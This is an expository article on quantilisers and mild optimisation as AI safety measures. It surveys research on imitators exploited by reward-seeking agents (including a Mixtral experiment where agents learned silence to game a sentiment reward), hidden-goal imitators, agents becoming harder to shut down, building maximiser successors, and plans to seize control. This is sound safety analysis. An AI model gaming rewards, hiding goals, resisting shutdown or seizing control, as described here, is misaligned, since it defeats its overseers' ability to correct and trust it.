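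The rewards cause this drift. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out in a comment that a model retrained on its own unselected outputs shouldn't change on average. But people can select outputs without meaning to. *No model collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes how people share the AI outputs they like and mock the ones they don't. Later models trained on internet text and images learn from those choices.

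As a safeguard, *Safety considerations* suggests ensuring that a fixed share of the training data, such as half, always comes from the original human records. Whether this works depends on q. Suppose that one human plan in a million is catastrophic, that such plans score highest, and that nobody notices and removes them. In each round, the developers mix outputs from the top tenth of the model's current distribution with an equal amount of human data.

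After one round, 5.5 plans in a million are catastrophic. The number then grows about fivefold each round, to 28, 141 and 703. After seven rounds, 8.8% of all plans and 88% of the top tenth are catastrophic. Without any human data, the whole top tenth would have been catastrophic after five rounds, so making half the data human delays the problem by only a few rounds.

The catastrophic share of the data, p, stays bounded over repeated rounds if the model's own outputs make up a smaller share of the data than the cutoff q. If model outputs are 5% of the data and q is 0.1, they add at most half of the previous round's p, and p never exceeds 1.9 in a million. But the model would also improve slowly.

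The author also hopes that new bad behaviour would spread slowly and hesitantly, giving people time to object. One commenter disagreed that it would take long to spread. In the calculation, both could be partly right, because a reviewer who checked 1,000 plans would probably see nothing wrong for the first three rounds but would see dozens of catastrophic plans four rounds later. Someone suggested to Jermyn that retraining in small steps might still avoid a sudden switch from imitating a person to imitating a deceptive AI. He found this only slightly reassuring, because there could well be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

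Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models directly on rewards for solving problems. The post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that this training aims at solving problems rather than mimicking humans, so human-level ability is no longer a natural stopping point. A model trained this way may write in a human style, but designers have less reason to assume that its base distribution p is close to the human one.

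#### The same plan in more capable hands

Even a perfect imitator of human plans can have a high p if something more capable than a human carries out the plans, as with the skilled grid agent. A person who plans to "contact everyone who might want to invest" would send a few dozen letters, but a more capable agent could send millions of messages, each designed to persuade its recipient.

Designers could avoid this by making the base distribution cover execution as well. The imitator would then predict each keystroke, at the speed a person would type it. Human records would be better evidence about this agent's p, but the agent would lose most of its advantage over a human employee.

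### Acts that an imitator can't rule out

An imitator can have a higher p than the people it imitates, even if nobody asks it for anything unusual. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximise reward within a KL limit around a Bayesian imitator. The imitator weights many hypotheses about how people choose their actions, based on how simple each hypothesis is and how well it has predicted the records. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

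Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to things that people do, but almost not at all for giving a small probability to things they never do. Suppose people never choose a catastrophic action, and the imitator matches them perfectly except that it gives such actions a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence of the human behaviour from the imitator is then only 0.0001 nats per choice, which would be hard to notice in training. But p has risen from zero to one in 10,000, which raises the highest possible risk at q = 0.01 from zero to 1%.

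An agent's KL divergence from the people themselves can be infinite even when its divergence from the imitator is zero. This happens if the agent copies an imitator that sometimes does things no person ever would.

#### Why novel situations make this worse

An imitator has the least evidence in situations that have never come up. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent can exploit this lack of evidence.

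1. Take any hypothesis about human behaviour that fits the records, and any event that has never happened in them.
2. Construct a new hypothesis that agrees with the old one until the event happens. After that, it predicts that people will act so as to get nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The records can't favour either hypothesis, because the two have made identical predictions so far.
4. The new hypothesis does start with a lower weight, because it takes longer to describe. Each extra bit of description halves its weight. But the goal "get as much reward as possible" has a short description, and so do many events.
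5. Once the event happens, the agent can behave as the new hypothesis predicts. The total KL cost is at most about the number of extra bits, however long the agent goes on doing it.

The penalty is limited because the imitator's predictions depend on the agent's own recent actions. Once the agent has taken several reward-seeking actions, the imitator gives more weight to the hypothesis that predicts them, so it assigns a higher probability to further reward-seeking.

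More human data barely helps. It can only rule out events that have already happened, and the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex extremely slowly as data accumulates (more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit). Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in your last month with the simplest in your second month of life. They add that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

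The theorem concerns a KL limit over the agent's whole life, and it matters much less for a quantiliser that makes a single choice. Suppose the extra description takes 200 bits. The reward-seeking hypothesis then has a weight of about 2^-200, and a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 can multiply its influence by only 100, so the risk from this source is negligible. But if the agent makes a choice every day, each choice can multiply the weight by up to 100 again, or about 6.6 bits. In the worst case, it would take a little over thirty days to offset the 200 bits.

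Ideal Bayesian reasoning over all computable hypotheses is impossible in practice. Cohen and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their negative results, but reply that the ideal is a very careful and open-minded reasoner. If such a reasoner fails, designers shouldn't assume that more careful machine learning will solve the problem.

#### The silent teacher

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. An agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's. The agent's reward depends on how positive the student's replies are, as rated by a small sentiment model. Mixtral is also the agent's base model, and the agent has a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

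With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student becomes silent too, and the rating model gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent uses much of its 20 nats to establish the silence in the first few turns. Mixtral itself then assigns a high probability to more silence, so the agent needs few further nats to continue it. The agent also learned to use single instead of double line spacing, which fits more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agents could only partly enforce the silence.

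The judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent gave empty replies even more often. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly does not reply when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited that error.

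This is good evidence that optimisation can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but weaker evidence about catastrophe. Silence is harmless, and its simplicity isn't a result of earning a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. The selection was also much stronger than in most examples of quantilisers. A quantiliser with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a q of about 0.000045, which falls to about 0.000000002 at 20 nats.

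#### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose a base distribution that gives an action no more probability than the person being imitated would. The imitator keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about how the person behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

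Suppose three hypotheses about an engineer are equally plausible. They give "email the supplier" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and "phone the supplier" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.29. The third hypothesis gives the remaining 0.01 to "break into the warehouse". An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and break in 0.33% of the time. The cautious imitator emails 50% of the time, phones 29% of the time, never breaks in, and asks for help the other 21% of the time.

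If the true hypothesis is in the set, this imitator's p can't exceed the human p. A quantiliser that limits each action to 1/q times the cautious probability then has a risk of at most the human p divided by q, even in novel situations. The quantiliser must not first scale the cautious probabilities up to add to 1, because that could raise them above the human ones. If they add up to less than q, the quantiliser will also sometimes have to ask for help.

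The true hypothesis will probably stay in the set if the test for plausibility is lenient enough. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a billion, 99% confidence requires the imitator to keep every hypothesis with more than about one part in 100 billion of the total weight. It will then ask for help often at first. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. For example, the probability of a request could fall as one over the square root of the number of choices made so far, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million choices.

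Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend approximating it with a handful of models unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance.

One commenter in an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that people can often judge a result even when they couldn't have produced the steps that led to it. Someone might reward an AI for curing malaria, even if it took steps no human researcher would take. A limit based on human actions would tend to prevent those steps, whether or not they were dangerous.

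Cohen has since worked on making the agent itself more cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which assigns some probability to receiving a large negative reward. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has a lot to lose, so it becomes averse to novel schemes.

### The case for imitation

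Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the silent-teacher experiment, defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Since training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs a very careful argument for it.

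Cohen and Hutter answer six such arguments. One is that a hypothesis such as "people achieve this goal optimally" is simpler than a full account of how people pursue the goal, so an imitator might adopt it and then act like a maximiser. They reply that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success, so the data would count against the hypothesis. They add that a version in which people act normally except in a few special situations would be needlessly complicated.

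Another argument is that an imitator might come to believe that it is writing the story of a superintelligence, and act the part. One reply is that it would then be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in a story but doesn't know how to carry one out. This also partly answers Jermyn's worry about deceptive characters. The reply is weaker if the training data includes the work of real AI systems more capable than human authors, which is the case that concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

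An imitator with a hidden goal, which copies people during training so that it can act differently later, is harder to dismiss. Cohen and Hutter argue that nothing in training would teach such a system that it exists in a lasting world that its outputs can change, and that training would remove the hidden goal. The part of the network that holds the goal only lets the human-like output through during training, so a part that let every output through would work just as well, and one that improved the predictions would work better. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

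Their defence is compatible with the theorem that an imitator gives real weight to reward-seeking, because the risk depends on how strongly the agent selects. Suppose the imitator's uncertainty makes p one in a billion. An agent that only imitates will almost never do anything terrible. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 has a risk of at most one in ten million. But an agent with a KL budget of 20 nats could take such an action almost every time, because making the action certain would require a KL divergence of only 20.7 nats. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward, and they think regulators should restrict the latter.

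Their claim also covers only extinction. People do cause market crashes, industrial accidents and wars, and a faithful imitator would sometimes do the same. If designers count these as catastrophes, p for human behaviour isn't zero, and a quantiliser can multiply it.

Jermyn concluded that quantilising adds little to a language model, because whatever makes the quantiliser more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. Quantilising also takes a lot of computing power. A cutoff of 0.01 requires roughly 100 samples for each choice and provides only about 6.6 bits of selection. He thought developers would probably do better to use the computing power for a larger model or more training.

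A commenter replied that quantilisers were meant to be safer than agents that don't start from a model of human behaviour, not to make such a model safer. The commenter had in mind cases where the training data is safe and the job doesn't need much filtering. The commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about the statistical burden of selection, and suggested reducing that burden by training a second model on the filtered outputs. Anyone quantilising that second model would first need a new estimate of p for it.

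The two sides compare quantilisers with different alternatives. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 can be up to 100 times as risky as a single random plan from the language model and still be far safer than a maximiser choosing from the same plans.

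## Base distributions over all outcomes or all programs

p is small when the base distribution is human behaviour, but several arguments about quantilisers assume a base distribution that nobody has vetted, such as one that treats every arrangement of matter as equally likely or one that generates computer programs at random. The p/q bound still holds for these distributions, but it gives no useful limit on the risk, because either p is close to 1 or the agent needs a very small q to achieve anything.

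### Every arrangement of matter

A critic in an online discussion argued that quantilisers shouldn't work because human values are fragile, meaning a world with a few important things wrong may be worth very little. If someone ranked every possible configuration of Earth's atoms by human values, most of the top 1% still wouldn't be worth much.

Suppose one configuration in a billion contains living people. A random draw from the base distribution is then almost certain to be a catastrophe (p is almost 1). A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 picks a configuration with living people only one time in ten million, even if its score matches human values perfectly. Narrower selection would make this agent safer, because at a q of one in a billion it would keep only the configurations with people in them. Quantilisers were designed for the opposite situation, where milder optimisation is safer.

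Someone replied to the critic that the base distribution covers actions, plans or policies, not configurations of atoms. A random draw from it is like a robot sending random commands to its motors, not skilfully steering the planet into a random state. The person replying conceded that they were also assuming that the quantiliser's own actions are the main thing that could push the world into an unfamiliar state.

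A humanoid robot that follows random motor commands falls over and lies there, which is safe but useless. Suppose that making coffee takes a sequence of 200 commands, with ten options for each, and only one sequence works. That sequence has a probability of 10^-200, so the agent needs a q of about 10^-200 to make coffee reliably. The bound then guarantees nothing unless the combined probability of all catastrophic sequences is lower than q. If people operated the robot by joystick and succeeded half the time, a quantiliser that used their behaviour as its base distribution could make coffee reliably with a q of 0.25.

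*Mild optimization* describes a more sensible distribution over outcomes, which is what would happen if the agent took no action. A quantiliser that uses it makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it would be without the agent. If a disaster has a one in a million chance of happening anyway, an agent with a q of 0.01 can raise that to at most one in 10,000. The same cap applies to good outcomes. If a cure for a disease has a one in 10,000 chance of arriving this year without the agent, the agent can raise that to at most 1%. According to the entry, this is also a problem in the long run, because if good futures are very improbable on the present course, a quantiliser would choose policies that fall short of them.

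### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that, for most goals, a quantiliser whose base distribution is uniform over the outcomes it could bring about favours the larger set of outcomes. It can usually reach that set only by staying in operation and keeping its options open.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives death a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so that death is the best outcome. Swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's produces a goal that favours survival. Of the six ways to assign the three values, four favour survival.

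A decision procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if a single swap of this kind turns every goal that makes it favour the first set into one that makes it favour the second. Maximisers, satisficers and agents that deliberately minimise their score are all retargetable from death to survival. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its goal is not retargetable.

A quantiliser with a q of 0.5 gives its top-ranked outcome a probability of 2/3 and its second-ranked outcome 1/3. Like a maximiser, it therefore favours death in the two cases where death ranks first and survival in the other four. In general, if survival offers n times as many outcomes as death and the outcomes are suitably interchangeable, at least n times as many variants of any goal favour survival as favour death.

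If every outcome is achievable and the designers shuffle the values at random, the cutoff q doesn't affect the average chance of any given outcome, because each outcome is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 1,000 outcomes, one of which is the agent's shutdown, the agent shuts down 0.1% of the time on average, whether q is 0.001 or 0.5. A larger q can also make the agent harder to switch off. If the designers give it a goal that ranks shutdown first, a maximiser always shuts down, but a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 does so only 10% of the time, because it chooses evenly among the ten best outcomes.

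Keeping options open is often harmless, as in Pac-Man. The result matters for catastrophe if most outcomes can happen only after the agent takes control away from people. If 99% of outcomes require this, p is 0.99, and the bound gives no guarantee for any q below 0.99.

This problem depends on weighting all outcomes equally. It doesn't arise if the base distribution is a player pressing buttons at random, because such a player usually dies early in the game, even though most of the possible endings require survival. A human base distribution also prevents it. If people take control in one plan in a million, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. No rearrangement of its goal can make it favour taking control, so it is not retargetable in that direction. The theorem covers only the uniform case, but the density ratio gives a rough threshold for the danger in other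 cases, since some goal could make the agent take control more often than not only if such plans had a base probability above q/2.

Counting variants of goals also gives little evidence about which goals designers would choose. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't establish the version of "instrumental convergence" needed to support the claim that AI may soon threaten human existence. In that version, agents with a wide variety of goals will pursue power because it helps them achieve those goals.

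### A random choice among high-reward states

An unvetted base distribution can work if good outcomes are common. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that picks at random among the states above a reward threshold. This agent needs no human record of which states are normal. If a fraction f of the states is corrupt, the agent loses at most 1 − (1 − √f)² of reward per step at the best threshold.

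| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Highest chance of settling in a corrupt state | Largest loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |

When corrupt states are rare, a hundredfold increase in their number makes the largest loss about ten times as big. A more capable agent could cause such an increase by finding new ways to interfere with its own reward signal.

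The guarantee assumes that high true rewards are plentiful, which is nearly the opposite of what the fragility objection assumes. If only one state in a billion were truly good and one in a million were corrupt with a high observed reward, the agent would settle in a corrupt state 99.9% of the time. Only some real tasks are like this. In the boat race, circling for the boost scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantiliser could choose from a large range of winning policies by giving up only about 20% of its observed reward.

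A second assumption, that the agent can always leave a state, rules out real catastrophes. Before making its choice, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, including all the corrupt ones. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is a period without reward. But if one of the states were a collapsed electricity grid, the agent would cause the collapse while exploring.

Everitt and colleagues also tested their quantilising agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged 0.05 with one goal tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with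 four. Choosing evenly among the tiles with high observed reward would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, so the agent did far worse than expected with one goal tile, and the paper doesn't explain why.

One of their examples shows that the meaning of "uniform" depends on what the designers count. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of slightly less than 1, and the other 99 all lead to the same corrupt state, which has an observed reward of 1. An agent that picks evenly between the two states ends up in the corrupt state half the time. A quantiliser with a q of 0.5 and a uniform base distribution over actions would end up there every time.

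### Every computer program

Counting programs might seem less arbitrary, since a program can describe any strategy. If the base distribution generates a program by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits has probability 2^-n.

In the 2021 LessWrong post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, Bar-Natan argued that a quantiliser with such a base distribution is little more than a maximiser with a limit on the length of its output. If q is 2^-n, the quantiliser performs about as well as a maximiser that can choose any strategy describable in n bits, though one of the two may need a fixed number c of extra bits to match the other.

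The quantiliser does at least as well for the following reason.

1. Take the best strategy that the maximiser can describe in n bits. Its base probability is at least 2^-(n+c).
2. This strategy and all those that score at least as well therefore have a total base probability of at least 2^-(n+c).
3. A quantiliser with q = 2^-(n+c) fills its slice from the top of the ranking, so it never needs to go below that strategy's score.

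The argument in the other direction uses a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that produces a fixed sequence that looks random.

1. Use the generator to produce a long list of strategies that is statistically like a sample from the base distribution.
2. About one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^-n of the ranking. The first one to qualify is very likely to be among the first 10 × 2^n strategies, because the chance that none of those qualifies is only about one in 22,000.
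3. Writing down its position in the list takes about n + 3.3 bits. A fixed number of further bits describes the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy at that position.
4. The maximiser could output this description. Since it picks the best thing that it can describe, it does at least as well as that strategy, which is effectively a random draw from the quantiliser's slice.

Both halves depend on how bits encode strategies. The coin flips must produce short programs with the right probability, which they do if no valid program is the beginning of another, or if a random strategy can finish early and ignore the remaining bits. The encoding must also allow a strategy to be described indirectly, through a program that computes it. If the agent is a robot, a strategy such as "walk to a computer and type in this program" would be enough. Bar-Natan leaves out smaller corrections,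 such as the extra bits needed to mark where a number ends.

The constant c matters a lot when q is large. A q of 0.01 amounts to only about 6.6 bits of selection. If c were 50 bits, the first half of the argument would show only that a quantiliser with a q of about 2^-57 matches a 7-bit maximiser, which doesn't help in assessing a cutoff of 0.01. The equivalence is informative only when n is much larger than c.

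Bar-Natan concluded that quantilisers are a failure, since MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and wasn't satisfied with that. Commenters replied that a quantiliser is only as safe or as capable as its base distribution. One compared a quantiliser with a q of 0.25 over a model of human behaviour to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for an imitation of a person. This restricts output in the same way, but whatever bits the superintelligence chooses, the result is something the imitated person might have done.

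#### A program that builds a maximiser

The base distribution over all programs includes some programs that build and run a maximiser. Suppose one such program has a base probability of 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, and its maximiser would cause a catastrophe.

| Cutoff q | Highest chance that the quantiliser picks this program |
|---|---|
| 2^-7 | 2^-33, or about 1 in 9 billion |
| 2^-20 | 1 in a million |
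| 2^-30 | 0.1% |
| 2^-39 | 50% |
| 2^-40 | 100% |

At q = 2^-7 the agent is very safe but nearly useless, because most random programs do nothing of interest. Suppose the shortest program that does the job directly takes 60 bits. The agent needs a q of 2^-59 or smaller to choose that program even half the time. At that q, the bound on the probability of choosing the program that builds a maximiser is well above 1, so it gives no protection, and if that program scores higher, the agent picks it every time. With this base distribution, a cutoff can be both useful and safe only if doing the job directly takes fewer bits than building something that will do it.

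The number of bits also depends on the tools available. A maximiser written from scratch might take 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits at eight bits each. If a powerful optimiser were available as an online service, a 50-character command, or 400 bits, might be enough to start it. The dangerous program would then be 2^39,600 times as likely, even though nobody had changed q or the agent.

*Embedded Agency* gives another reason to distrust a very large space of programs. A space rich enough to contain agents will contain some with goals of their own, and these agents have an incentive to appear to serve the searcher's goal so that their programs are selected. Catastrophic programs of this kind would therefore tend to rank near the top, which would bring the actual risk closest to the bound.

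### Handing the job to another agent

A human base distribution may also include the option of building a maximiser, which a quantiliser could then select. This worry first arose with satisficers, as in Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A maximiser's results would clear the satisficer's threshold, so building one is as acceptable to the satisficer as any other plan, and it may be less work than solving the problem directly.

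*Mild optimization* describes satisficing as "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable": a satisficer approves of remaining a satisficer, but also of becoming something else. A ban on building optimisers would be hard to write because even a thermostat brings one part of the world to a chosen temperature, and many ordinary steps in an agent's reasoning could pick the best option as easily as a random good one.

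A quantiliser is less likely to delegate only because its density ratio limits how often it can do so. Suppose d is the probability, under the base distribution, that the agent hands the job to a maximiser. At q = 0.01, if d is one in 100,000, the quantiliser delegates at most 0.1% of the time. If d is one in 200, it can delegate up to half the time, and if d is 1% or more, the bound allows it to delegate every time. Plans that delegate to a powerful optimiser would probably score well, so the agent could come close to these limits.

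The value of d can rise without any change to the agent. If the engineers whose work supplies the base distribution start giving difficult jobs to automated optimisers, an updated imitator will learn to do the same. Most of those optimisers may be harmless, but p then depends on the safety of every system the engineers have started using.

*Embedded Agency* frames the objection as a doubt that quantilisers "tile", meaning that they build successors that make decisions the same way they do. Building an outright maximiser may be unusual under a human base distribution, but a quantiliser could still build a slightly less mild version of itself, because it is normal for an engineer to adjust a setting.

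A quantiliser's cutoff can shrink quickly over generations if each quantiliser builds its own successor. Suppose that when engineers design a successor to a quantiliser, 90% of their designs keep its cutoff, 9% make it ten times smaller and 1% make it a hundred times smaller. Designs with smaller cutoffs rank higher because they get higher proxy scores. A quantiliser with a q of 0.1 chooses from the top tenth of these designs, all of which have a smaller cutoff than its own, and most likely builds a successor with a q of 0.01. That successor chooses from the top 1%, so it builds one with a q of 0.0001, which then builds one with a q of 0.000001. If p for an ordinary job is one in a million, the bound on the probability of catastrophe rises over these three generations from one in 100,000 to 100%.

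At least 1% of engineers would have written each design in this example. The theorem still holds, because the first agent's p has to include whatever its successors do. But designers who estimated p from ordinary jobs would have left out the successors' actions, and the true p could be close to 1.

A limit on outcomes would deal with delegation more directly than a limit on plans. If the agent may not make any outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it would be without the agent, the limit applies whether the agent causes the outcome itself or builds something that does. But the agent would have to predict what its creation will do, and *Embedded Agency* describes reasoning reliably about a more intelligent successor as an unsolved problem. Existing formal results cover only a few simple kinds of agent, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold.

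*Mild optimization* calls for a measure of optimisation that includes the optimising done by anything the agent creates, so that a plan could qualify as mild if it builds another mild agent but not if it builds a maximiser. It describes finding this measure as the main unsolved part of mild optimisation. It says progress will probably come mostly from theory, because the problem is hard to reproduce in current learning algorithms or in a toy example.

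## Hard tasks and long sequences of actions

An agent that reliably does what people almost never manage has to behave in ways people almost never do. This can take one very unusual choice or a long run of fairly ordinary ones. In both cases, the density ratio of its overall behaviour can be enormous, even if the cutoff for each choice looks cautious.

### Conditioning on success

Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution succeeds at some job with probability s. An agent that insists on success could draw plans until it finds one that will work, then carry it out. Successful plans that are also catastrophic have a total base probability of at most p, so the agent's risk of catastrophe is at most p/s.

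This is the single-choice bound with s in place of q. A quantiliser that scores success as 1 and failure as 0 behaves exactly this way when its cutoff equals s. It can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/q, so succeeding with probability r requires a q of s/r or less. The ceiling on risk is then at least rp/s, so accepting failure half the time only halves the ceiling.

| Share of base plans that succeed | Density ratio needed for certain success | Highest risk if p is one in a million |
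|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100% |

Designers can choose q, but the task and the base distribution determine s. As one commenter on quantilisers argued, someone who wants an AI to cure cancer wants it to do something unlikely, so they can't also restrict it to likely actions.

The ceiling assumes that every catastrophic plan would also succeed at the job. If only a fraction f of them would, the risk is fp/s. Suppose one plan in 100,000 succeeds at the job and one in a million is catastrophic. If catastrophic plans succeed as rarely as other plans, requiring success doesn't raise the risk. If f is 1%, the risk is 0.1%, and if f is 100%, it is 10%. For an easy job such as painting a car, most catastrophic plans are presumably accidents, which have little to do with success. A catastrophic plan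 for curing cancer might involve extraordinary skill at engineering living cells, which would also help with the cure. So f could well be higher for harder jobs.

A more capable source of plans can lower the ceiling if it raises s by a larger factor than p. Suppose the new source makes catastrophic plans 100 times as common, at one in 10,000, but makes successful plans 1,000 times as common, at one in 100. The ceiling for certain success falls from 10% to 1%. The operator gets this benefit only by raising q as the plans improve, because the ceiling rises a hundredfold if q stays fixed.

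A small p doesn't make an agent safe if s is also very small. One critic of quantilisers pointed out that good plans may be tightly constrained, while plans with a subtle flaw in one step can vary widely in the others. Suppose a job has 20 steps. At each step, people choose a sound approach 10% of the time, one with a hidden flaw 1% of the time, and one that plainly fails the other 89% of the time. Only about 15% of the plans that appear to work are sound throughout. With 100 steps, fewer than one in 10,000 are. If a single hidden flaw in an otherwise working plan is enough for a catastrophe, p in the 20-step case is about 6 × 10^-20, but an agent that only picks plans that appear to work still causes a catastrophe 85% of the time.

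Taylor left open how an organisation could use a conservative agent, such as a quantiliser, to drastically reduce the danger from other people's AI, for example by shutting down rogue projects. Whether this would be safe depends largely on p/s for that task.

### Are most plans for a superhuman goal lethal?

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that nearly all plans that succeed at a hard enough task are lethal. His example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. He thinks that if someone picked a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written down and would achieve this goal, carrying it out would kill everyone with very high probability.

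He argues that succeeding at a hard task usually requires acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, because these help with almost any goal. People are a possible threat because they could build a rival AI, and their bodies, food, water and air are resources that could be used for something else.

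Almost every random plan does nothing, so both s and p are tiny here. Bensinger's claim is about their ratio. If he is right, lethal plans make up nearly all of s, and a quantiliser that used this base distribution would almost certainly kill everyone if it succeeded.

Bensinger says the danger comes from the task itself, and calls it a misconception to blame something murky about "agents". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that agents trying to achieve goals are exactly what worries him. Bensinger's framing is more convenient for a quantiliser, because p includes lethal plans regardless of the motives behind them.

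A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that conditioning on success alone would make lethal plans dominate. Taking over the world adds steps to a plan, and those steps greatly reduce the plan's weight if each extra bit of length halves it. Suppose a harmless plan takes 1,000 bits and works half the time, while a version that first seizes control takes 1,020 bits and always works. The extra 20 bits divide the lethal plan's weight by about a million relative to the harmless plan's, and conditioning on success only doubles it. Lethal plans would dominate only if there were more than about 500,000 such variants for each harmless plan. There could be that many if seizing control works no matter how the details of the plan are filled in.

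A maximiser would choose the lethal plan in this example because that plan always works. The commenter suspected that much of the danger in the argument comes from an unstated assumption that the AI maximises its chance of success. But the shortest description of a way to do a superhumanly hard task may be a program that searches for a way to do it, which raises the problem of programs that build maximisers.

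The argument also holds only if real AI systems resemble this random draw. Bensinger says that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. Quintin Pope, another researcher, replied that the usual method of training neural networks is nothing like sampling at random from the networks that perform well. He added that human plans also came from a search process, and Bensinger agrees that human plans don't look like random ones.

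The dispute then moved to what "random" means. Any way of generating plans counts as random sampling from some distribution, so calling plans random is no evidence of how dangerous they are. One participant suggested restating the argument to say that the distribution of human plans has unusual features that come from human biology and culture, and that large neural networks lack those features, so their plans will differ from human plans far more than people's plans differ from each other's. Others answered that language models learn from human writing and pick up human-like habits of thought. The restated argument is more plausible, but it only gives a reason to expect p to be higher than for people, not a reason to expect nearly all successful plans to be lethal.

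Another commenter pointed out that the user of a predictive model can ask how a human would pursue the goal, and follow that, instead of asking for a plan that achieves it. Bensinger would then have to show separately that the plans humans are predicted to use tend to be lethal. These predicted human plans are the quantiliser's usual base distribution, and relying on them brings back the problem of a small s. A person asked to invent whole-brain emulation by next year would almost certainly fail, but thousands of people given fifty years might have a reasonable chance. Designers could therefore raise s by allowing plans that use more people and more time, if they can wait that long.

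Bensinger says that a solution requires the system to sample from a much narrower space of plans, which are still powerful enough for at least one world-saving task but far less dangerous than the rest. This requirement is close to the specification for a base distribution.

### Exempting the intended effect

Taylor's paper proposes a variant that might avoid the trade-off between power and safety. In this variant, which MIRI describes as "targeted-impact" quantilisation, the designers require the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. The agent might then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising. Jermyn says in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that he couldn't follow the argument. The condition at the end of Taylor's section looked to him exactly like the one for an ordinary quantiliser, so it seemed to produce the same agent.

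A limit on plans leaves little room for an exemption. Suppose the designers count only harm outside medicine as a cost. The ordinary bound already covers that harm, because it holds for every non-negative cost. But if one plan in a million cures the disease, an agent with a q of 0.01 finds the cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. To get the cure reliably, the designers have to lower q to about one in a million, which raises the ceiling on harm outside medicine along with the ceiling on all other harm.

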